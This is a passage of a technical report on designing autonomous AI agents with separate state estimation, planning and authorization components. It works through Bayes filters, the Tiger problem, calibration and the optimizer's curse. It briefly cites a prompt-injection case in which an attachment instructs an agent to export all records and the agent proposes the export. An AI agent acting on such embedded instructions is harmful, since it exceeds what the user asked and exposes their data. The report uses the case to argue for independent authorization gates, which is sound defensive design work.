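# Separating State Estimation, Planning and Action Authorization in Autonomous AI Systems

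## Three jobs and three kinds of uncertainty

An autonomous AI system is a machine or program that works toward a goal without a person choosing each of its actions. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots and software agents that edit databases. Each runs a loop in which it observes, decides on an action, carries it out and observes again, because the action has changed what there is to see. On every pass, the system has to work out what is true, choose what to do, and determine whether it is allowed to do it.

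Engineers can give these jobs to one component or build a separate one for each. The three-way split combines two older ideas and has no single founding work. Control theory separates estimating a machine's condition from steering it, and computer security separates requesting an action from permitting it.

A delivery robot that comes to a closed door in an office corridor faces all three jobs at once. It must determine whether the door is locked, whether the best route goes through it, and whether the robot may open it. A camera image of the lock can help determine whether the door is locked, which can inform the choice of route, but it has no bearing on whether the robot may open the door, because that depends on what the building's manager has decided.

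| Job | Question | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| State estimation | What is the world like now? | Observations, past actions, the previous belief | A belief: a probability distribution over the states the world might now be in |
| Planning | Which action would best serve the goal? | The belief, the goal, a model of what actions lead to | A proposed action or sequence of actions |
| Authorization | May the system carry out this action? | The proposed action, the rules or limits in force, the facts those rules mention | Approval, refusal, or a question to someone who can decide |

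The planner is the component that proposes actions, and the authorizer is the component that approves or rejects them. No action runs unless the authorizer approves it before dispatch, the moment when the system sends the action to a motor, a tool or an outside system. Authorization includes both permission checks and safety checks. A permission check applies rules about who may do what, to which object and under which conditions, such as whether delivery robots may open the door at this hour. A safety check tests whether an action keeps a physical system within safe limits, such as whether the door could swing into someone standing behind it.

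### What each job is unsure of

The robot's belief about the door might assign a probability of 0.7 to "locked" and 0.3 to "unlocked". The belief at time t is b_t(s) = P(s | h_t), the probability of each possible state s given the history h_t of observations and actions so far. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same form to an LLM agent, a large language model run in a loop in which it reads results and calls tools. The hidden state includes database contents and server load, which the agent can infer only from observations such as search results and error messages. The agent's belief may not exist as a readable output. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats it as implicit, and describes failure as the point where the belief has drifted from the true state and the agent keeps acting on that belief.

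Observation can reduce this uncertainty. The robot can look again from another angle or press the handle, and a handle that will not turn might raise the probability from 0.7 to 0.98. The rule for such updates is the Bayes filter. Pressing the handle is also the start of opening the door, so the robot may need permission even to collect that evidence. A second look does not always help. *Embodied Semantic Communication for Collective Autonomous Agents* (2026) follows the usual division of uncertainty into aleatoric, which comes from noisy sensors and ambiguous data, and epistemic, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. Repeated readings can average out noise, but they do little for a robot whose training never included this make of lock.

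A belief is judged by its calibration. Of the estimates an estimator makes with confidence q, a share q should prove correct in the long run. For example, seven in ten of the doors to which the robot assigns a 0.7 probability of being locked should turn out to be locked. Calibration alone is a weak requirement. If 70 percent of the building's doors are locked, an estimator that assigns 0.7 to every door is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the robot choose between them.

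The planner takes the 0.7 and weighs consequences. Suppose that going through the door takes 30 seconds if it is unlocked, that a locked door wastes 20 seconds, and that the detour takes 120. With probability p that the door is locked, trying it costs on average

30(1 − p) + 140p = 30 + 110p seconds,

which beats the detour as long as p stays below about 0.82. At 0.7 the average is 107 seconds and the robot should try the door. At 0.98 it is 138 seconds and the robot should go round.

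Part of the planner's uncertainty is about events that have not happened yet, such as a meeting letting out into the corridor on the detour, and no measurement of the present can remove it. A planner should be judged by its results over many runs, such as parcels delivered, time spent and things broken, because a robot that is right to try every door with a 0.7 probability of being locked will still find about seven in ten of them locked. The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes also crediting a plan for the safe alternatives it keeps open, which matters most where a mistake is hard to undo.

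That sum does not include permission. The authorizer may be unsure whether the proposed action falls within a grant or a hard limit. For example, if the manager has cleared the robot for "interior doors on delivery routes", it may be unclear whether that includes a fire door. A planner would average over the possibilities, but an authorizer should refuse or ask someone who can answer, because a 60 percent chance that the grant covers the fire door does not give the robot partial permission to use it.

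An authorizer can err by approving an action it should refuse or by refusing one it should approve. Its record needs the rates of both errors, since an authorizer that refuses everything never approves wrongly. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, call these errors unsafe acceptance and over-defense, and their tests show a trade-off between them. Their gateway sits between an LLM agent and an organization's data and uses each user request to create a short-lived certificate of what that request covers. In 306 trials with language models on synthetic tasks, no unsafe action was completed, but the unsafe acceptance rate was still between 0.09 and 0.27. All of these acceptances were drafts that the system stored without executing. An added normalization step eliminated them too, but substantially reduced the useful work completed.

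### Confidence and permission

The case for a separate authorizer is that confidence that an action would help is not evidence that the action is allowed. The robot may be 99 percent sure that the door is unlocked and just as sure that the shortcut saves 90 seconds. Even if it is right about both, the manager may not have cleared it to go through.

The gap arises easily with LLM agents because their credentials often cover more than any one request needs. Zhu and Wang describe a user who asks an agent to summarize an attachment that contains an instruction to export all records. If the model then proposes the export and the agent's credentials cover it, a check on credentials alone will allow it, even though the user asked only for a summary. They conclude that "the model's selected tool is insufficient evidence of authorization".

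Confidence can still play a part in authorization, but only to narrow permissions, not to widen them. In Zhu and Wang's design, the system asks a clarifying question when it has low confidence about what the user meant, and offers a draft or a preview of the effects when confidence is medium. It executes immediately only when confidence is high and risk is low. It refuses an action that the standing policy forbids, even when confidence is high. They write the rule as P_session ⪯ P_static, meaning that the permissions for a given request are never wider than the standing ones.

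If a planner treats permission as one more consequence to weigh, with a finite penalty for using doors it has no clearance to open, it can still choose such a door when the detour is long enough. For a door that is certainly unlocked, a penalty of 100 seconds makes the planner take the 120-second detour, but it will use the door once the detour takes longer than 130 seconds. An infinite penalty would prevent this, but the planner is then applying a hard rule, and nothing else enforces that rule if the planner is faulty or someone has misled it.

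The claim is about confidence that an action would be beneficial. Confidence about the state of the world does matter for authorization when a rule has a condition. For example, applying the rule "may open the door when nobody is behind it" requires an estimate of whether anybody is there. Usefulness can also be a good reason for the manager to widen the grant, in which case the manager changes the rule and the authorizer applies the new one.

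### Where the division comes from

Robotics had its own three-part scheme long before LLM agents. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) recounts that in the mid-1980s the dominant view in AI divided the control of a mobile robot into sensing, planning and execution. Sensing turned sonar or camera data into a world model, planning turned the model and a goal into a plan, and execution ran the plan much as a computer runs a program. Information flowed one way. Lecture notes from Stanford University place this sense-plan-act design among the earliest robot architectures and cite the usual benefits of dividing a system into subsystems, which engineers can then reuse, validate and unit-test. The scheme has no step that checks whether a plan is permitted, so execution carries out whatever plan it receives.

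Rodney Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, objected to dividing a robot's control system into a chain of functional parts. He pointed out that such a robot cannot run until every part exists, and that a later change to one part must either leave its interfaces alone or require changes to neighboring parts. He divided the system by task-achieving behaviors instead. The lowest layer avoids contact with objects, the next wanders without hitting things, and higher layers explore, build maps and eventually make plans. The lowest layer is a complete working control system, and each new layer acts by replacing signals inside the layers beneath it.

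Gat traced the troubles of both designs to stored information. A sense-plan-act robot fails when the world changes while it is planning. A purely reactive robot stores almost nothing, so it can run into a wall that its sonar detected a moment ago but no longer detects. He also noted that there is no record of a flawless complete run by Herbert, the soda-can-fetching robot that marked the high point of Brooks's approach. Around 1990, several groups independently developed a three-layer architecture. A controller runs fast feedback loops with little or no memory, a sequencer runs routines that keep track of the past, and a deliberator runs slow computations about the future, such as route search.

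These layers divide work by speed and amount of deliberation, so they do not correspond to estimation, planning and authorization. In Gat's robot Alfred, the only entrant to complete the coffee-delivery event at a 1993 robot contest, all three layers did state estimation. The controller estimated the distance to the wall and discarded implausible sonar readings, the sequencer tracked the robot's turns, and the deliberator matched those turns against a map of the maze to find the robot's location. The controller also contained what this report calls a safety check, a rule that stopped the robot when an obstacle came too close, but the description includes no permission check. Gat acknowledged that the architecture largely ignores sensor processing and world modeling.

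*Hierarchical Control*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives a small example of the same thing in a delivery robot with three layers. One layer works through a list of locations, one heads for the current target while avoiding obstacles, and one steers. In the general scheme, each layer computes its next belief state, its commands to the layer below and its report to the layer above, but none of these functions returns a permission. The textbook calls a single pipeline from perception through reasoning to action a bad architecture, mainly because it is too slow. It also expresses doubt that any description of the world is independent of how it is used. If that doubt is justified, it is a reason not to design an estimator without regard to the planner that uses it.

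Two recent overviews of robotics do not include a separate authorizer. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) lists the questions that a system must answer: what it should do, whether it can do it under current conditions, how to do it safely, and whether the execution worked. It puts safety checks before execution but does not list whether the system has permission, although it says elsewhere that a system's composition and its decision authority need separate descriptions. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* separates state estimation from planning but describes the output of planning as an "authorized course", which seems to make permission part of the plan.

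The idea of a separate authorizer comes from computer security, where a program that requests access to a file does not decide whether to grant it. Every such request must pass through a reference monitor, which checks it against rules that someone else has set. Simplex is a parallel design for physical limits that keeps an advanced controller separate from a trusted safety mechanism. *ADF-EA* (2026), a system for governing robot execution, counts Simplex among its foundations.

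### Four senses of "separate"

A modular system has components with defined outputs that people can inspect and test separately. In an end-to-end system, one learned model, trained as a whole, maps observations to actions. LLM agents include both kinds. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) distinguishes a language model that outputs actions directly from one that writes a formal description of the problem and leaves the plan to an external solver. Many systems fall somewhere in between, so "separate" describes different arrangements in different systems.

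In a functional separation, the system produces a belief, a plan and an authorization decision at distinct steps, regardless of which components produce them. Cao and colleagues split an agent into a reasoning policy, which has no outside effects, and an action policy. They note that the same LLM may serve as both, in which case only the runtime program separates them.

*Agent-BRACE* (2026) jointly trains two models, a belief model and a policy. The belief model turns observations into a list of statements about the world, each with a verbal label of its uncertainty, and the policy chooses actions based on that list. People can read the list, but the belief model may not work as well with a different policy.

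*How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) separates belief tracking, planning and revision by an LLM in code, as layers that an experimenter can switch on one at a time. The version with planning added uses the same belief code as the version with belief tracking alone, so comparing them isolates what planning contributes.

*Authority* concerns which component can stop an action. *Faramesh* (2026) puts planning and prompting outside the trusted part of the system, and no action takes effect in the outside world unless a deterministic function approves it. It describes authorization as "advisory to reasoning but mandatory for execution". *AgentCap* (2026) takes its policy from the people who deploy the agent, never from the model. The gate only enforces that policy, so it lets through any action the policy wrongly allows. *ADF-EA* extends this separation to the record of events.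 A robot's planner may propose the next step, but only qualified evidence of an effect counts as progress.

Cao and colleagues would place such a gate earlier. They argue that checking finished proposals is fragile because the checker has to anticipate every possible violation. They would instead mask forbidden actions while the model is still generating, giving those actions zero probability. The model still doesn't control the check, because the constraints come from a specification outside it, which someone has to write correctly. If the mask removes "open the door", that action's probability passes to the remaining actions in proportion to what they already had, and the robot does one of those instead of visibly refusing. Unless the mask keeps a log, no one learns that the model would otherwise have chosen to open the door.

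A single model can separate functions without separating authority. For example, an LLM can be prompted to write its belief, its plan and a line stating whether the plan is permissible as three separate, readable outputs. If the surrounding program dispatches the plan regardless, or treats the model's own line as the decision, no independent component can block the plan, and a document that misled the model about the plan may also have misled it about the permission. A system can also separate authority without separating functions, as when a small gate controls whether an end-to-end model's actions are carried out, even though nobody can tell the model's estimation from its planning.

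## State estimation: from observations to a belief

To produce a belief as a separate output, a system needs a rule for revising that belief each time it acts and observes. The standard setting for such a rule is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a mathematical description of acting in a world that the agent cannot fully see. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought methods for solving POMDPs from operations research into AI. A POMDP consists of:

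- a set of states S, such as "locked" and "unlocked";
- a set of actions A, such as pressing the handle or taking the detour;
- a set of observations, such as "the handle turns";
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- observation probabilities Z(o | s′, a), the chance of observing o when action a has led to s′;
- rewards R(s, a), the payoff for taking action a in state s.

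"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The agent receives observations but never the state itself. A POMDP also does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because most actions, like pressing the door handle, do some of both.

Kaelbling and colleagues divide the agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which maps each belief to an action. Control theory's separation theorem gives conditions under which engineers can design the two separately without losing performance. The division covers estimation and planning but has no component for authorization. A POMDP can represent a ban only by penalizing the action in the reward function R or leaving it out of the action set A.

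### The Bayes filter

The estimator starts with the old belief b, the action a that the agent has just taken and the observation o that followed. The Bayes filter computes the new belief b′ in two steps:

Predict: b̄(s′) = Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Correct: b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) b̄(s′) / Σ_x Z(o | x, a) b̄(x), where x runs over all the states

The prediction step moves probability to the states that the action is likely to have produced. The correction step multiplies the probability of each state by the chance of seeing the observation o in that state, then divides by the total so that the probabilities again sum to 1.

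Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor of four squares, numbered from west to east. Square 3 is the goal, and the other squares all look alike. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and a robot that runs into an end wall stays where it is. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be in squares 1, 2 and 4, and it moves east. The predict step gives probabilities of 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300 for the four squares. If the robot then doesn't see the goal, the correct step sets square 3 to zero and divides the others by 0.667, which gives a belief of 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the probability of square 4 is 0.74, even though the robot has seen only squares that look alike.

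The belief can replace the whole history of actions and observations, because a planner uses history only to forecast rewards and observations. The expected reward of an action is Σ_s b(s) R(s, a), and the chance of observing o next is Σ_s′ Z(o | s′, a) Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s). History enters both formulas only through b. The next belief also depends only on b, the action and the new observation, so the same argument applies at every later step. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore have the same best plan.

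This holds only if the model is correct, and only for the rewards in the model. A belief about whether the door is locked does not record how many times the robot has tried the handle. If a rule allows only three tries, the count has to be part of the state or kept in a separate log that the authorizer can read.

The main practical obstacle is the number of possible states. Six yes-or-no facts make 64 states, and thirty make more than a billion, so most estimators approximate the belief. A particle filter keeps a weighted sample of possible states. A Kalman filter represents the belief as a normal distribution, which is compact but does not suit every problem. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an office robot whose belief puts almost all the probability on two places, the northeast corners of the fourth and seventh floors. A single normal distribution would be centered somewhere between them.

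### The Tiger problem

The same paper contains a small problem that researchers still use as a test. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, for a penalty of 1, and hears the tiger behind the correct door 85 percent of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

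At the start, the tiger is equally likely to be on either side. If p is the probability that it is on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves p unchanged, and each report changes it only through the correction step. After two reports of "left", p is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.97. A report of "right" cancels a report of "left", so p depends only on the number of "left" reports minus the number of "right" reports.

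| Lead of "left" reports over "right" | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Average payoff from opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.99 | +9.4 |

An agent with only one decision left should open a door if its belief that the door is safe exceeds 0.90, because opening then has a higher expected reward than listening, which has a reward of −1. For an agent with more decisions to make, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best rule is to listen until the reports for one side outnumber those for the other by two. When they reduced the accuracy of the reports to 65 percent, the required lead rose to five. A lead of four would already give a belief of 0.92, but listening again still has a higher expected total reward than opening a door.

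Now suppose the estimator passes on only the most likely state. That state is "tiger on the left" after one report and also after three agreeing reports. The planner receives the same input in both cases, so it cannot wait in one and act in the other. If it acts on the most likely state, it opens the right-hand door after the first report and loses 6.5 on average.

### Agents that reread their transcripts

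Most LLM agents have no filter. At each step the surrounding program gives the model a transcript of events so far, and the model writes the next action. In the Tiger problem, the reports "left, left" and "left, right, left, left" both give a belief of 0.97, so they call for the same action, but the LLM receives two different texts. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, point out that nothing in how an LLM works makes its action probabilities equal for two such texts. Order, length, formatting and earlier reasoning can all affect the output. Prompting the model to reason step by step changes the text it works from but does not guarantee equal probabilities.

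However, the transcript contains everything needed to compute the belief, so an LLM that computed it correctly would lose nothing by rereading the transcript. Whether LLMs do so reliably is an empirical question. *PABU* (2026) notes that long transcripts also add irrelevant material and require more computation at each step. Shortening them can remove information about uncertainty. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticizes agent memories that store a conclusion drawn from noisy observations as a plain fact. For example, a note that reads "the tiger is on the left" omits the 0.85 probability that it is there.

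Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine is a program outside the LLM that runs the Bayes filter. At each step it gives the LLM a fresh prompt that lists the states and their probabilities instead of the transcript, and the LLM chooses an action. Histories that lead to the same belief therefore produce the same prompt.

They tested it with gpt-4o, a 2024 model, on 40 episodes of the Tiger problem. One comparison agent received only the latest report. Another kept a summary of its belief in its own words and rewrote it at each step. Both opened a door on the first turn of every episode and succeeded in 32 of 40. Their average return was −12, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. The agent that received the exact belief listened 1.45 times on average before opening a door. It succeeded in 38 of 40 episodes, with an average return of about 3. The LLM seemed to use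 the numbers. When the experimenters removed the correction step, the belief stayed at 0.5, and in 23 of 25 episodes the agent was still listening when time ran out.

The advantage is less certain than the 95 percent success rate suggests. A second run of the same setup succeeded in 21 of 25 episodes, or 84 percent, with an average return of −9.23. The 95 percent confidence interval for the main run's return is −4.41 to 8.24, which includes zero, although the paper describes it as excluding zero. The written belief's recorded scores also exactly match those of a 50-50 belief, which the experimenters assigned whenever they could not extract probabilities from a summary. The summaries may have contained no usable probabilities, in which case the comparison shows little about agents that write down good probabilities.

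Chattopadhayay and Halder planned six comparison agents but only had the budget to run these two. They did not run the agent that rereads its transcript, so their argument about transcripts remains untested.

They also ran the three agents on a larger task, a simulated attack on a network of six machines. Each machine is either vulnerable or hardened, which makes 64 states, and scans give false results 10 to 15 percent of the time. The agent with the written belief had the highest average return (7.87, against −2.80 with the exact belief and −5.40 with none), but the intervals overlap so much that the order means little. In a sample of 24 pairs of histories that implied the same belief, the agent with the written belief was somewhat less consistent.

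In both tasks the filter used the simulator's own probabilities, so it had a correct world model, supplied by hand. Neither task tested the predict step much, because listening does not move the tiger and the simulated machines never changed state.

### Learning to estimate without a model

Nobody can write down the transition probabilities of a company's file system or of the web. *PABU* makes this point about LLM agents in general, so it trains one LLM both to write a compact belief in text and to choose actions from it. *Agent-BRACE* trains a belief model and a separate policy jointly.

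At each step, the belief model uses the goal, the previous belief and the new observation to revise its list of labeled statements. The seven labels range from "confirmed" through "probable" and "possible" to "unknown". Its instructions forbid it to write plans or recommendations. The policy model receives the goal, the list and the latest observation, but not the transcript, so its input stays about the same length however long the task runs.

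The belief model first learns its output format from examples written by GPT-5.4 mini. Then both it and the policy are trained by reinforcement learning. The policy's reward is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. The belief model's reward is the average of four scores, or 0 if its output breaks the required format. The first score rises when the model adds new facts and drops outdated ones. The second measures whether its statements are true, with half credit for a true statement that has the wrong label. A larger LLM judges both. The third score rewards using the full range of labels, and the fourth depends on whether the task succeeds.

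The resulting list only roughly approximates a probability distribution. If the key is in either the chest or the drawer, the list can label both places "possible", but the labels do not show that ruling out one place makes the other certain.

The benchmarks are text games in which the agent moves between rooms and handles objects. The models were trained only on a game called Quest, with at most 15 steps per episode, then tested on 200 harder games of each of three kinds, with up to 100 steps. With a 3-billion-parameter base model, the average success rate was 72.8 percent, compared with 58.3 percent for a single model trained by reinforcement learning to output actions directly. With a 4-billion-parameter base, the rates were 79.3 and 74.0 percent. The larger version did worse than the direct model on the Cooking games, with a success rate of 69.0 percent compared with 75.5 percent. On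 ALFWorld, a separate benchmark of household tasks, it succeeded 30.7 percent of the time, compared with 27.9 percent for the direct model, but took about twice as many steps.

*Agent-BRACE* also tested versions with parts removed:

| Version | Average success, 3B base | Average success, 4B base |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Only two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3% | 65.3% |
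| Belief model rewarded for task success alone | 71.3% | 60.8% |
| Belief model frozen while the policy trains | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| Frozen model that writes plain summaries without labels | 39.4% | 45.3% |
| Direct model with no separate belief | 58.3% | 74.0% |

The comparison with two labels is the clearest evidence that degrees of uncertainty help, because both models were still trained. The drop to plain summaries looks much larger, but in that version the belief model was also no longer trained. Compared with the frozen version, removing the labels lowered the score by about 12 points.

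The frozen version is the most direct evidence on whether engineers can build an estimator separately, and it did worse than having no separate belief. One explanation is that a belief model has to adapt to the policy that uses it. Another is that the frozen model was a poor estimator because it wasn't updated during reinforcement learning. To tell these apart, someone would have to train a belief model for accuracy alone, freeze it, and then train a policy on its output.

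The truth and updating scores did not help everywhere either. Removing them lowered the larger version's average success rate from 79.3 to 75.3 percent but raised its success rate on Cooking from 69.0 to 82.0 percent, so a belief that the judge scores higher is not always more useful to the policy.

### How estimators break

The Bayes filter's belief is only as accurate as its model. Suppose the reports in the Tiger problem are 65 percent accurate but the filter assumes 85. After two agreeing reports, it computes a probability of 0.97 that the tiger is behind the door they indicate, when the correct figure is 0.78. Opening the other door then loses 14.7 on average instead of gaining 6.7. The arithmetic is correct at every step, so checking it would not reveal the fault. A missing state is worse, because no amount of evidence can give it any probability. If the robot's model contains only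 "locked" and "unlocked", the filter will divide all the probability between those two states even when the door is jammed.

The filter in Chattopadhayay and Halder's system raises a flag when its model completely rules out an observation. It does not detect a report that is merely less reliable than the model specifies. The update rule can be wrong too. An earlier published version of their algorithm gives a wrong belief whenever an action can change the state, because it leaves out the predict step. A correct belief can also be out of date by the time the system acts on it.

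Counting the same evidence twice makes the belief overconfident, even when the evidence is good. The filter's correction step assumes that each report is independent of the others, given the state. If one report of "left" enters the filter twice, the belief rises to 0.97 when it should be 0.85, and the agent opens a door at an average loss of 6.5. An LLM agent can easily make this mistake, for example by finding two web pages that copied the same source, or by saving its own guess to memory and later reading it back as a fresh observation. To prevent this, the estimator has to record where each piece of evidence came from, because the belief alone does not include that information.

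Some designs build in overconfidence to keep planning simple. *Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to mark facts about a scene as true, false or unknown. Even these three values let a planner choose actions to resolve the unknowns relevant to its task, such as opening a drawer to see whether it was empty. In ten simulated runs per task, using real photographs, the system succeeded at clearing out a drawer 80 percent of the time, against 10 percent for the best alternative. When the task was to find and discard empty sealed boxes by weighing them, it succeeded in 70 percent of runs and the alternatives in none. The alternatives also used an LLM as the planner, whereas this system used a classical planning program, so the belief may not account for all of the improvement.

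Zhao and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that perception is always correct and that a known fact never becomes unknown again. If the vision model mistakes a full cup for an empty one, the belief cannot represent any doubt about whether the cup is empty. In the Tiger problem, such an estimator would record the tiger's position as known after one report, and the planner would immediately open a door.

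### Measuring calibration

The usual test of calibration is to group an estimator's claims by stated confidence and count how many in each group were true. The Brier score summarizes the whole record in one number. For yes-or-no claims, it is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A perfect estimator scores 0, and one that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

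Suppose that 28 of a building's 40 doors are locked. An estimator that gives every door a 0.7 probability of being locked has a Brier score of (28 × 0.09 + 12 × 0.49) / 40 = 0.21. Another assigns 0.9 to 30 doors, of which 27 are locked, and 0.1 to the other 10, of which one is locked. Its score is (27 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 + 1 × 0.81 + 9 × 0.01) / 40 = 0.09. Both estimators are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a lower, and therefore better, score because it better distinguishes locked doors from unlocked ones.

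But the Brier score penalizes false certainty only lightly. If the second estimator rounded its probabilities to 1 and 0, it would be certain and wrong about four doors, yet its score would rise only from 0.09 to 0.10. Its logarithmic score, minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true outcome, would be infinite. Chattopadhayay and Halder report both scores. They sum the Brier score over all states, so a 50-50 belief about the tiger scores 0.5 on their scale, not 0.25.

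In *Agent-BRACE*, the Brier score fell from 0.40 at the start of an episode to 0.28 by step 14, while the share of statements labeled "confirmed" rose from 21 to 52 percent. Even 0.28 is worse than the 0.25 that random guessing would score, though the paper describes the score as well below 0.25. The scoring is partly responsible, because it treats "unknown" as a probability of 0, while the belief model's instructions define it as having no evidence. Early in an episode, 68 percent of the statements labeled "unknown" were true, and each of these added 1 to the total, where a probability of 0.5 would have added 0.25. The judge that decided which statements were true was also the same type of LLM that supplied the training scores.

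The high-confidence labels were more reliable. Statements marked "almost certain" were true at least 91 percent of the time, and "confirmed" ones at least 95 percent. Whether that is good enough depends on the stakes. In the Tiger problem, opening a door at 91 percent confidence roughly breaks even, while at 95 percent it gains 4.5 on average. At 85 percent it loses 6.5, so a small error in the probability assigned to "almost certain" can make opening the door a bad bet.

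## Planning from a belief, and when it can be designed apart from estimation

Even a perfectly calibrated belief does not settle what to do. The planner combines the belief with a goal and a model of consequences, and proposes an action or a whole plan. If b(s) is the belief and V(s, π) is the total reward that the model predicts for following plan π from state s, the planner looks for the plan with the largest value of

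Σ_s b(s) V(s, π).

A plan can contain branches, such as "press the handle, and take the detour if it doesn't turn".

The planner can choose a poor plan even when the belief is exact. Its model may be out of date, for example if it still lists the detour as 120 seconds when building work has lengthened it to 300. Its horizon may be too short. A robot that looks only 60 seconds ahead cannot tell a 120-second detour from a dead end, because neither reaches the goal in that time. Its search may also be incomplete. Ten possible actions at each of ten steps give ten billion sequences, so most planners examine a small sample and may miss the best one.

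These faults interact when the model is learned. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) points out that a planner is not confined to the kinds of behavior in the model's training data. The planner often proposes unusual action sequences, the model predicts their results badly, and small errors accumulate from one predicted step to the next. Its remedy is to correct the trajectories the planner produces and train the model further on them.

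### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the plan with the highest estimated value creates a bias of its own. If each of a planner's value estimates is noisy but unbiased, the highest estimate is likely to be one whose error happened to be favorable, so it will be too high on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

The proof takes one line. Let i be the plan with the highest estimate and j the plan that is truly best. Then

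estimate(i) − true(i) ≥ estimate(i) − true(j) ≥ estimate(j) − true(j).

The left inequality holds because no plan has a higher true value than j, and the right one holds because no plan has a higher estimate than i. The last difference averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the first difference averages at least zero.

The excess grows with the number of plans the planner compares. If all the plans are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected excess is 0.56 standard deviations of the error for two plans, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten, according to Smith and Winkler's figures, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. For larger numbers of plans, Chen and Tyler (1999) give the approximation Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/n)), where n is the number of plans and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.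 For 1,000 plans, it gives about 3.2 standard deviations.

If the plans are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the planner chooses. But it can choose badly when it compares the plan with the highest estimate to one whose value it knows well. Suppose a robot has ten risky plans, each truly worth 0, with estimates that have a standard deviation of 1, and one safe plan that it knows to be worth 1. At least one risky plan will look better than the safe one 82 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent if there were only one risky plan. Considering more risky plans therefore makes the robot's decision worse.

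The excess shrinks when the plans differ more in true value. For three plans whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the excess is 0.54 and the planner picks the best plan 73 percent of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the excess is 0.21 and the planner picks the best plan 92 percent of the time. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives these figures. The original article understated the excess, at 0.22 and 0.05, because of a simulation error. Errors that all the plans share also reduce the excess. If the model underestimates every route by the same 20 seconds, the ranking does not change.

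Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation. Suppose that shortcuts in a building usually save about 20 seconds, with a standard deviation of 10. A robot estimates that one shortcut will save 40 seconds, with a standard deviation of 30, and that another will save 30 seconds, with a standard deviation of 5. Bayes' rule moves the first estimate most of the way back to 20, from 40 to 22 seconds. It moves the second, more reliable estimate only from 30 to 28, so the robot should take the second shortcut. The correction removes the bias if the prior is right. Ben-Haim objects that a planner often has no good source for these probabilities.

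Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how much damage this kind of selection does in practice. They tested planners that use a learned model to predict the visual result of a sequence of actions and search for the sequence whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. One common search procedure, the cross-entropy method, samples 300 sequences, keeps the 30 best, samples 300 more that resemble them, and repeats. After each round, Tian, Wen and Li ran the current plan in a simulator to see whether it worked.

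In the Wall task, where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, 56 percent of plans succeeded after 11 rounds of search. Success fell to 39 percent after 30 rounds and 28 percent after 60, although the model predicted better results throughout. The search had moved from plans that worked to plans whose results the model predicted wrongly. Of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, seven ended with a failing plan on 14 to 68 percent of the problems they had solved in an earlier round. The other six did so on at most 8 percent, so a longer search is not always harmful.

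On Wall, the model's predicted cost distinguished failing plans from working ones about as well as chance. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to look at two consecutive predicted states and infer the combined action that would lead from one to the other. They penalized a plan if the inferred action differed from the planned one. This raised success on Wall from 39 to 76 percent and added at most 3.1 percent to planning time on any of the models. Part of the problem on Wall was that some position labels in the training data disagreed with the images. A model fine-tuned on corrected labels reached 82 percent, which suggests that the long search mostly found and exploited that one defect.

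### When the two designs separate

The separation theorem states that planning and estimation can be designed separately when the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian (normally distributed) and the cost is quadratic, meaning that it grows with the square of the error and of the control effort. The best controller then consists of a Kalman filter, which estimates the state, and a rule that multiplies the estimate by a fixed gain. In these systems, the controller does not need to act more cautiously when its sensor is poor, and the estimator does not need to be most accurate about whatever the controller will do next.

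The simplest example is a cart on a track. Its distance from the target is x, the controller's push is u, and a random disturbance w also moves it:

x′ = x + u + w, y = x + v.

Here x′ is the next position, y is the sensor's reading and v is the sensor's noise. Let w and v each have a variance of 1, and let the penalty for each step be x² + u².

The controller doesn't know x, only an estimate x̂. Given everything observed so far, the expected squared distance is

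E[x²] = x̂² + Σ,

where Σ is the variance of the estimation error. A push changes x̂, but it cannot change Σ. The filter knows u and adds it to its own prediction, x̂ + u, so the error of that prediction is

(x + u + w) − (x̂ + u) = (x − x̂) + w.

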